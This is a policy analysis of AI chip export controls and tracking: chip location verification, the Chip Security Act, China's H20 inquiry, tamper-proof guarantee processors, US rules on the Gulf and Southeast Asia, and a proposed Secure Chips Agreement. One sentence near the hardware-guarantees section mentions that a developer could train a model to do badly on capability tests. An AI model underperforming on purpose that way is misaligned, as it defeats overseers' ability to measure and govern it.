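A server at a known address sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret code in an isolated part of the chip that the owner should be unable to copy. The server checks the signature, which confirms that this particular chip replied, and records how long the reply took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

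greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from a server to a chip and back, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. An owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow for a private radio link and use a limit of 1,500 km.

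The usefulness of timing a chip's replies depends on geography. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore is consistent with a chip in Malaysia but rules out mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove little, because the Chinese border is only about 150 km away. To rule out China, the chip would have to reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could use up much of that time. Replies to several servers narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

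The method cannot show who is using a chip or for what. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia over a network, the chip stays where it is and passes every check. A chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a firewall. Anyone who extracted the private key could send correct replies from an approved building while the chip ran somewhere else. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) notes that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. A demonstration shows that the timing works, but it doesn't test whether a motivated owner with a laboratory could extract the key.

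### What the Chip Security Act would require

The latest full public text of the Chip Security Act is the version its House sponsor offered as an amendment to the defence bill on 28 June 2026 (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Eastland reported on 4 December that the chip bills had undergone "minimal changes" since then, so details may differ in the final package.

The June text covers AI chips on the US control list, computers that contain them and functionally equivalent products, but only if they are for data centres. It excludes central processors and network switches. It applies to chips that a company exports or transfers abroad, not to chips inside the United States. Each of these chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo or another country the Commerce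 Department names.

The department could accept periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, or periodic attestations in which an American company, its subsidiary or another firm the department trusts confirms that it can account for all its chips. It could also accept the timed replies described above, or any other method that gave it enough confidence. Requirements could vary by region and by company. Microsoft might only have to file attestations for its own data centres abroad, while an unfamiliar company in a country with a smuggling problem might have to accept location checks.

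| Time after enactment | Step | Date if the president signs in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce Department reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | It publishes a proposed rule | September 2027 |
| 1 year | It issues a final rule requiring a mechanism | December 2027 |
| 2 years | It completes a first assessment of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
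| Up to 4 years | It may require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

Congress has loosened the bill since its introduction. Rehman (2026), a reader without legal training, compares the versions in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and finds that the first, from May 2025, gave the department 180 days to require a mechanism. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year but still required a mechanism "that permits location verification". Under the June 2026 text, the department could accept audits alone.

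The duty to report diversion has weakened too. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the final rule must require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, including when they find signs of tampering. In the June text, the rule only "may include" this requirement. If that wording survives, the department could write a rule under which a company that loses track of its chips has no duty under the act to tell anyone.

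Rehman also objects that owners can move chips in or out before a periodic inspection, and wants random visits, as in nuclear inspections. Random visits would need staff that the bureau may not have. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the March version of the bill, assumes ten additional employees and $12 million of spending through 2031. Ten people could write the regulations and process reports, but chipmakers and their customers would have to do most of the checking.

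### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

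Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, had concluded in September that timed replies were also the cheapest option. In October, Nvidia avoided the technical question when it replied to MIT Technology Review, saying instead that known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. Even its low figure of 290,000 H100-equivalents is more than three-quarters of the computing power of all the Ascend 950PRs that Huawei planned to make in 2026.

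On 30 November 2026 Nvidia largely gave up the claim that tracking was impractical when it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, so that the Bureau of Industry and Security can audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia had introduced it in December 2025 for customers to monitor their own equipment. The company also promised to keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery.

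The software covered more than 100,000 processors at the time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, so Nvidia was tracking about one in 200. Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or what penalty customers would face for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Customers who run the software as instructed will be easy to track, but they are the least likely to be smugglers.

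Investors did not seem to expect customers to resist the requirement. Moran (2026) reports in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* that shares in two neoclouds it could affect, IREN of Australia and Nebius of the Netherlands, rose by about 9 per cent after the announcement. Both companies depend on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could as easily have announced something worse for them. The price change is not evidence of how a buyer would react if its government regards the United States as an adversary.

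### The Chinese inquiry into the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, said it had summoned Nvidia that day over security risks in the H20 chip. It told the company to explain possible "backdoors", meaning hidden ways into the chip, and to submit supporting documents.

The regulator gave two grounds in its notice. The first was that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, evidently a reference to the Chip Security Act, which was then about two months old. The second was that American AI experts, whom the regulator did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

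Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company argued that such features would give hackers a way in.

Neither side proved its case in public. The regulator's notice described no test of an H20 and identified no flaw in one. Even if the technology for remote shutdown was mature, Nvidia may not have put it in this chip. Outsiders could not check Nvidia's denial either, because the company keeps much of its hardware design and firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) secret. Beijing also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20, because it was already steering companies towards domestic chips. The episode is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor. It does suggest that a government needs little to justify distrust, because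 the bill Beijing had in mind was still in committee and did not require a kill switch.

Congress has since tried to reassure buyers. Under Huizenga's June text, nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or anything else that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. But the clause doesn't forbid the department from requiring these under other powers. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect. Because the US government could decline to renew the licence, a buyer could reasonably regard it as a kill switch.

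Friendly buyers have concerns as well. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location checks could weaken the systems that rely on the chips, including those of American allies. The risk depends on the mechanism. An inventory adds nothing to the chip, while a timed reply needs a connection to an outside server, which attackers could target. Even then, a chip that only signs numbers gives attackers much less to exploit than one that accepts commands.

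### Tracking and the decision to build

Tracking can make a buyer more or less likely to make its own chips. In the earlier example, a buyer that puts the chance of a cutoff (q) at 0.2 expects to lose 20 if it imports. Making its own chips would cost 30, so it imports.

Suppose this buyer comes to believe that the maker of a tracked chip could also disable it. A shutdown would be worse than an end to sales, because the buyer's existing data centres would stop too. If a shutdown would cost 250 and the buyer puts the chance at 5 per cent, the expected loss rises by 12.5, from 20 to 32.5, and building becomes worthwhile. This is true even if the buyer has no evidence that a shutdown is possible.

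A second buyer starts with q = 0.35 because Washington suspects its companies of reselling chips. It expects to lose 35, so it has reason to build. If it accepts tracking and Washington then trusts it more, q might fall to 0.2. Because the buyer is a US ally, it puts the chance of a shutdown at 1 per cent, so its expected loss would fall to 22.5 and it would keep importing.

The bill's sponsors had the second kind of buyer in mind. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) presents better detection of smuggling as a way to give more partner countries "streamlined and larger shipments". The June 2026 text requires the Commerce Department to report on ways to relax export rules for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms, but does not require it to relax any. A buyer would therefore accept the tracking before it knew what it would get in return.

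### One seller's rule covers one seller's chips

The United States can legally require Nvidia to add a security mechanism to its chips. It may claim authority over some of Huawei's chips too, but it cannot make Huawei install such a mechanism or make a data centre in Shenzhen respond to American servers. In 2025 foreign suppliers provided nearly 60 per cent of the AI processors sold in China, so a rule covering every foreign chip would have reached at most that share. UBS forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have 88 per cent of the market in 2028, and if so, the same rule would reach only 12 per cent. Washington most wants to know about Chinese developers' computing power, but most of the new chips available to them would be untracked.

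The act would also miss some older chips, because it would apply only to exports and transfers after the rule takes effect. A chip already abroad would need no mechanism unless it changed hands or moved to another country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold another 1.1 million, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

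A tracking rule may also help competitors that sell untracked chips. Some law-abiding customers would rather not report to a foreign government, and Huawei could offer them untracked chips, although in 2026 it could barely supply its Chinese customers. To address this problem, Huizenga's text would require the Commerce Department to assess foreign AI chips every year. The department could waive the act's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and harmed national security, and if its other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of untracked foreign chips. The growth of chip industries abroad could thus reduce the coverage of American tracking or end it altogether.

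### Hardware that rivals could both trust

A tracking system that covered both Chinese and American chips would need the agreement of both governments, and neither would trust hardware that the other controlled. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design meant to solve this problem. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

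Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record the AI chip's activity and sign statements about it. Processors in different machines could combine their records, so a company could prove it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by preventing the AI chip from running without proof that it was near a trusted server.

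If sensors detected someone trying to open the enclosure, they would trigger a tamper response that erases its secret keys, so the chip could no longer sign valid statements. The response could also destroy the AI chip by burning out microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper-response system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, which addresses part of the Chinese regulator's worry.

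The design would be open source, so that any government could look for backdoors. But a published design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Petrie and colleagues therefore want monitoring of the supply chain for enclosures and guarantee processors that satisfies every party. One way to check finished units would be to take apart a random sample. Suppose 1 per cent of a large batch contains a hidden change that inspectors would recognise if they saw it. A sample of 300 would include at least one altered unit with a probability of

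1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Sampling chips works well against cheating on a limit, because a state would need many altered chips to gain much hidden computing power. But a sample can easily miss a single altered chip, which might be enough for espionage if it is in the right building.

A shared system would also have to include every new chip, not just those a company chose to equip. Koopmanschap and Barten envisage following each chip from the fab through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, which would require inspecting fabs under a treaty. For chips without built-in security, inspectors might measure electricity use and network traffic from outside, though it is unclear whether such measurements can cover every case.

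### Who holds the keys

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could stop the chip unless its owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. This would keep security up to date and let governments change the rules as AI developed. Whoever signs the updates could also shut chips down. They leave open who should have that power. The options range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, meaning an agreed number of governments that must sign together.

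For two rival states, the choice of quorum matters as much as the hardware. The table shows three hypothetical arrangements.

| Arrangement | Can one state change the rules alone? | Can one state shut down the other's chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Both must sign every update | No | Yes, by refusing to sign |
| Either can sign any update | Yes | Yes, by signing a rule that stops them |
| Either can renew the old rules, but both must sign new ones | No | No |

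The last arrangement removes the fear of a shutdown. The chips would still block whatever the agreed rules forbade, but if one state found a way around those rules, the other could not close the loophole without the cheater's signature. Letting the injured state close it alone would bring back the kill switch. Adding neutral states to the quorum could help if both rivals trusted them not to take sides.

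Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their system is feasible, but they list several unsolved problems. The enclosure must withstand attacks by governments, and early versions may have to settle for weaker security and simpler rules. As of April 2025, encrypted computing on Nvidia's processors did not yet work across many chips at once, and large AI models need thousands. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests of its abilities. Inspectors would struggle to confirm that an army could not replace the monitored chips in its weapons during a war. Even a perfect system would govern only the most advanced AI, because less demanding models can run on other hardware.

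They expected two sources of demand to pay for the early development. AI companies want to protect their models from theft, and American export rules were starting to require secure data centres abroad. The second source weakened a month later when the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The Chip Security Act would only partly replace it, because the June text does not direct the department to require physical hardware changes for location checks.

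### One standard or many

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for chip-level checks under an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He warns that older hardware, the scale of such a system and civil liberties concerns would cause difficulties. Supporters of such a body can also argue that manufacturers and importers would prefer one standard to many national ones.

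Manufacturers' best argument is that national rules can contradict each other. If the United States required chips to answer American servers and China banned chips that did, Nvidia could not sell the same product under both rules. Something similar happened with Wi-Fi in 2003, when China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own encryption standard. Foreign companies could obtain the standard only by working with selected Chinese firms. Intel and others objected, the US government supported them, and China postponed the requirement indefinitely in 2004.

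But manufacturers may want no mandatory standard, or their own. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the American requirement without proposing an international one. In its November statement, Nvidia expressed confidence in limits set by Congress and the administration, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. The statement also made Nvidia's own software the tool for checking location. An open standard would make it easier for customers to leave Nvidia, because they could manage its chips and its competitors' chips with the same system.

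Importing countries would gain more from a universal standard. They could undergo one inspection instead of several and switch suppliers without changing their monitoring arrangements. They would also have a say in rules that Washington now writes alone. But a country that can choose between American and Chinese suppliers might get better terms without one, by making the suppliers compete to monitor less. A flaw in the standard would also expose every chip at once.

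The Common Criteria, a standard for testing the security of computer products, is a more modest precedent. About 30 countries, including the United States, Japan and India, accept one another's certificates, so companies don't have to repeat the tests in each market. But the general agreement covers only the less demanding levels of testing, and China is not a member. Governments keep the most sensitive evaluations to themselves or within a smaller group of allies. A standard for AI chips would require the United States and China to trust each other's evaluations at the most demanding level.

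## Importing countries and the exchange of access for oversight

Most countries do not make AI chips and have little prospect of making them soon. The United States has offered many of them a bargain. They get American chips, and in return they accept oversight, which can mean securing data centres, reporting where chips go and keeping certain users out. An importer gains from accepting if

(q₀ − q₁) × D > s

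An importing country should accept oversight if doing so reduces its expected loss from a cutoff by more than the cost of the oversight, including any customers it has to turn away. Suppose the loss from a cutoff is 100 and the cost of oversight is 10. A government that expects acceptance to lower the chance of a cutoff from 0.35 to 0.2 reduces its expected loss by 15, so it should accept. If it thinks Washington may rewrite the terms anyway, it might expect the chance to fall only to 0.3. Its expected loss then falls by 5, so it should refuse. The value of the bargain therefore depends heavily on how far the importer trusts the terms to last, and they have changed repeatedly since January 2025.

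### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the controls on AI chips and added one on the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions for favoured countries and buyers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the intended exchange, in which buyers who accepted security measures would get the chips needed to train the best models.

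The rule sorted countries into three tiers, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | No national quota |
| Second | Most other countries, including India, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | National quotas, with separate allowances for approved data-centre operators |
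| Third | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Almost none |

A customer in the second tier could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or roughly 1,700 H100s. It first had to certify that it would follow the rule's terms. JD Supra adds that the bureau wanted advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, which is about 200 H100s. Larger orders counted towards a national quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

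790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 50,000 H100s

A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security.

Data-centre operators could apply for an approved status that gave them their own allowance. An operator from a first-tier country could place at most 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside that tier and had to give 60 days' notice before building in a new country, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. It could place at most 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. An American cloud company with a million chips could therefore have installed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the basic quota for all of Malaysia's unapproved buyers combined. This would have made it easier for second-tier countries to host American computing power than to acquire their own.

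Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second tier, and two European commissioners publicly objected. Nvidia and Oracle also opposed the rule. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that customers in the second tier would stop relying on American supply and turn to China. His argument was stronger for the long run than for 2025, when Huawei could not meet demand even in China. Governments plan power stations and data centres many years ahead, and a quota let them work out exactly when American supply would run out.

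On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau promised a replacement "in the future" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*) and meanwhile enforced the older, narrower licence requirements. It did not formally remove the tiers, the small-order exception, the approved-operator status and the control on model weights until November 2026 (A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026)).

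The Diffusion Rule set out its terms in advance, so an importing country could compare the oversight it would have to accept with the chips it would receive. But the United States dropped the quotas four months later, and a government that had begun negotiating to double its quota would have wasted that work. Governments that had not acted lost nothing, which gave importers a reason to wait before complying with the next American rule.

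### What the Gulf states offered

The Trump administration turned to deals with individual governments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had cheap energy and money to invest, but since 2023 they had needed American licences for advanced chips. American officials had worried in particular about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had used Huawei equipment. G42 began removing that equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under security terms that the two companies had worked out with the American and UAE governments.

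During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the American and UAE governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. The UAE chip figure in the table comes from a Reuters report on a preliminary agreement. The Saudi figure comes from Nvidia's announcement about chips for Humain, a state-owned AI company.

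| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Promised investment in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | $600 billion, later raised to almost $1 trillion |
| Chip plans in May 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Several hundred thousand for Humain over five years |
| US approvals in November 2025 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42 | The same for Humain |
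| Conditions on those approvals | Security and reporting requirements | Security and reporting requirements |

The investment figures are hard to take literally, since the UAE's promise exceeds two years of its economic output. The plans also called for far more chips than were approved. Even so, each company received permission for more than twice the basic three-year quota that the Diffusion Rule had set for a whole country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's B300 processor at about 54,000 TPP, so the 35,000 approved for each company come to 1.89 billion TPP.

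In July 2026 the bureau wrote the UAE's position into a regulation. The bureau's reasons included the UAE's commitment to export controls, its commercial ties with the United States and its role in an American military operation (Baker McKenzie, 2026). According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), advanced chips still need a licence to enter the UAE unless every recipient and user is on an approved list. The list includes the UAE government and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Others can apply to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. Approved recipients still need a licence to pass the chips to companies with Chinese headquarters.

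G42 and its cloud company, Core42, are also on the list, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies by then. This is an unusually demanding condition for access. The UAE would keep the data centres on its soil, but its leading AI company would be much more subject to American law. Such an arrangement would do little for a government that wants AI chips in order to depend less on foreign powers.

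Other importers can see from the Gulf deals that Washington rewards governments willing to give up Chinese suppliers, but that the reward depends on money and military ties few of them can match. A country without those assets has no published standard to meet, so it cannot easily estimate how much oversight would lower its risk of a cutoff.

### Export promotion and Pax Silica

The US government also promotes the exports it restricts. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for selling complete AI systems abroad. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, and the government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Exporters still need any licence the law requires.

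A package can suit an importer that lacks the engineers to assemble its own system. It also makes leaving harder, because a country that has bought its chips, cloud services and models from the same group must replace all of them at once. In the terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, the purchase makes the buyer better off while it has access but worse off if it loses access, which increases American power over it.

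In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar, the UAE and India followed in early 2026. The declaration is not binding and does not exempt members from export licences. Washington named Singapore as a diversion risk less than a year after it joined. Membership may help a government win projects and investment, but Singapore's case suggests that it does little to protect chip supply.

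### Megaspeed and the market for rented chips

After October 2022 Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. Operators in Southeast Asia built data centres partly to serve Chinese customers. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to an Indonesian data centre's 32 racks of Nvidia GB200 chips, which held about 2,300 processors.

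The Institute for Progress estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* takes these figures from Nikkei Asia. The institute's totals, given earlier, were 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027 and 8.8 million at the end. If the shares refer to those totals, Chinese companies would be renting the equivalent of about 1.15 million H100s at the start of 2027 and 2.9 million at the end. The estimate helps explain why Washington stopped treating rental as a minor gap.

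Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rented chips in Malaysia and elsewhere to Chinese customers. American officials suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal regardless of the rules on rental. According to the US government's account in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's sites. The Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation. Megaspeed said on 15 November 2026 that it complied with all applicable laws, according to Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*.

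By mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, American enforcement in Southeast Asia depended partly on relations with Beijing, which importing governments cannot control or predict.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 16 November. The rule was to take effect when published in the Federal Register, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates to 19 November, although ETV Bharat reported that it took effect immediately.

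The bureau now decides case by case whether exporters may send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the bureau considers how well the country's export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement. These criteria show the five governments what to improve, but the rule sets no score or date at which a country leaves the list. Officials can also add countries, so governments not on the list have reason to worry too.

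A&O Shearman describes a presumption of approval for the UAE and for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia. Singapore therefore faces a less favourable review than Saudi Arabia, even though it is a founding member of Pax Silica.

To use the exemption for American-owned buyers in the five countries, the exporter must file monthly reports on the chips, the buyer and the destination. Limiting the exemption to American-owned buyers makes sense for enforcement, because Washington can punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. But it also gives Amazon or Microsoft an advantage over a local competitor that wants to build a data centre in the same country. The Diffusion Rule and the UAE list also favour American owners of data centres abroad.

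The limit of 12 million TPP on remote access applies to all data centres outside the United States, including American-owned ones. Five GB200 racks exceed it, and the 32 racks in Indonesia came to nearly seven times the limit. The new limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a single second-tier customer buy each year without a licence.

Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the exporter must presume it serves restricted companies unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing their chips between sites that share work, because the bureau counts linked data centres together. To rent 1.15 million H100-equivalents without a licence, Chinese companies would need about 1,500 unconnected data centres, each just under the limit. They could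 run many AI services that way but could not train one large model across the sites.

Operators that already served Chinese customers on a large scale had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt if the supplier reports it. The exemption could matter to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system, but it does not cover systems that generate text, images or video.

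Two features of the rule make it harder for importers to trust. First, operators had relied on the bureau's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The bureau now claims that its 2023 controls already covered chips in a data centre whose main user was a Chinese company, and it has told violators to report themselves. If Washington can reinterpret an old rule, complying with the current one offers less protection. Second, the limit doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing capacity in Virginia that a Malaysian operator would have to refuse to provide. Malaysia could reasonably call this unfair competition, although American officials can watch a data centre in Virginia more closely.

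### How the five governments can respond

Singapore and Malaysia had moved towards cooperation in the week before the rule. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether companies had sent chips on from Malaysia, and said the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". The trade minister also announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

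Singapore and Malaysia have different stakes in cooperating. Singapore's role as a trading hub depends on trust in its customs declarations, so it has its own reason to punish false ones. Malaysia gains more from the data centres and could lose Chinese tenants by cooperating. Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil are also trying to attract data centres, and each must weigh Chinese investment against American supply. All five governments can still ask for changes, since the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives governments another reason to cooperate.

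### Malaysia's choice between oversight, Huawei and its own chips

Malaysia has tried all three possible responses to uncertain supply. The table compares them using hypothetical numbers, including a loss of 100 for Malaysia if supply is cut off and a 0.35 chance of a cutoff if it does nothing.

| Choice | Expected loss from a cutoff | Cost of the choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 35 | 0 | 35 |
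| Accept oversight, which lowers the chance to 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Accept oversight, which lowers it only to 0.3 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Arrange a second supplier that can replace 10% of the chips | 31.5 | 5 | 36.5 |
| Arrange a second supplier that can replace 40% | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Build a complete chip industry | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Malaysia accepted some oversight in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for exports and transfers of American AI chips. The United States still put Malaysia on the list of diversion risks 16 months later. American officials can argue that a permit requirement only helps if the government enforces it, and the Megaspeed inquiry gave them reason to doubt that Malaysia had. But the listing gives Malaysian officials less reason to expect that accepting more oversight would lead to better treatment.

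Malaysia briefly tried to use a second supplier. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that a national AI project would use Huawei's Ascend chips, but the government withdrew the statement within days. The US Commerce Department had warned the week before that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls and lead to penalties, including prison. In the table, the warning raises the cost of the second supplier, and it may also raise the chance that American companies stop selling. Huawei's shortage of chips was probably an even bigger obstacle. As Chinese output grows, the case for a second supplier could move from the 10 per cent row to the 40 per cent row even if American policy stays the same.

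Malaysia's chip programme, the National Semiconductor Strategy of May 2024, offers at least 25 billion ringgit in support, then worth about $5.3 billion. A single advanced fab can cost several times as much, so the government has concentrated on chip design and packaging. In March 2025 it agreed to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for processor design licences and training.

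A Malaysian AI chip would still need a foreign fab, probably TSMC's, and the November 2026 rule covers that step too. According to Holland & Knight, designers from outside Taiwan and certain allied countries cannot become "authorized", so a foundry needs a licence to ship their advanced AI chips unless the bureau has approved the designer individually. Malaysia is not one of those countries, so its design programme would give it little protection if the United States cut off supply. India is one of them, and its designers appear able to qualify. It has put public money into fabs as well as design, but its first large fab will use processes too old for advanced AI chips.

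Packaging could help Malaysia more, by giving it bargaining power. The country does about 13 per cent of the world's chip testing and packaging, and Intel has built an advanced packaging plant in Penang. American companies would lose production if a dispute disrupted these plants, so Washington has a reason to avoid one. Malaysia's chip spending is therefore more likely to bring this kind of influence than an independent supply of chips, and accepting oversight remains its best option as long as Washington gives enough in return.

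### A Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a version of the bargain that would not depend on a deal with one seller. Its model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and gain access to civilian nuclear technology.

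Each participating state would first regulate "frontier" AI, meaning the models trained with the most compute. A developer would have to notify its government before a training run above a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations. Later, the developer might need a risk assessment, outside tests and official approval. An International AI Agency would then check whether each country's regulation met a common standard. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a registry and a unique identity for each chip, then add records of every transfer, random audits and security features in the hardware.

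Belfield argues that chips suit such a regime even better than nuclear goods do. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

The hardest test would be a state that wanted to attract AI developers by leaving them unregulated. It would stop receiving new chips but keep those it had. Belfield's figures give a rough idea of how fast it would fall behind. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and he considers a run of 2 × 10²⁹ possible by 2030. That is growth of 10,000 times over the seven years from GPT-4's release, or about 3.7 times a year. At that rate, a cluster that could train a leading model at the cutoff would have about a fourteenth of the necessary computing power two years later.

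Denying chips would work fairly quickly against attempts to train the largest models. It would work slowly against other uses, because the state could keep running existing models on its old chips, and better algorithms would let those chips do more. Developers could also rent chips in a certified country to serve the unregulated one. To prevent this, the agency would need rules on remote access much like those of November 2026, and governments would have to let it see data centres' customer records.

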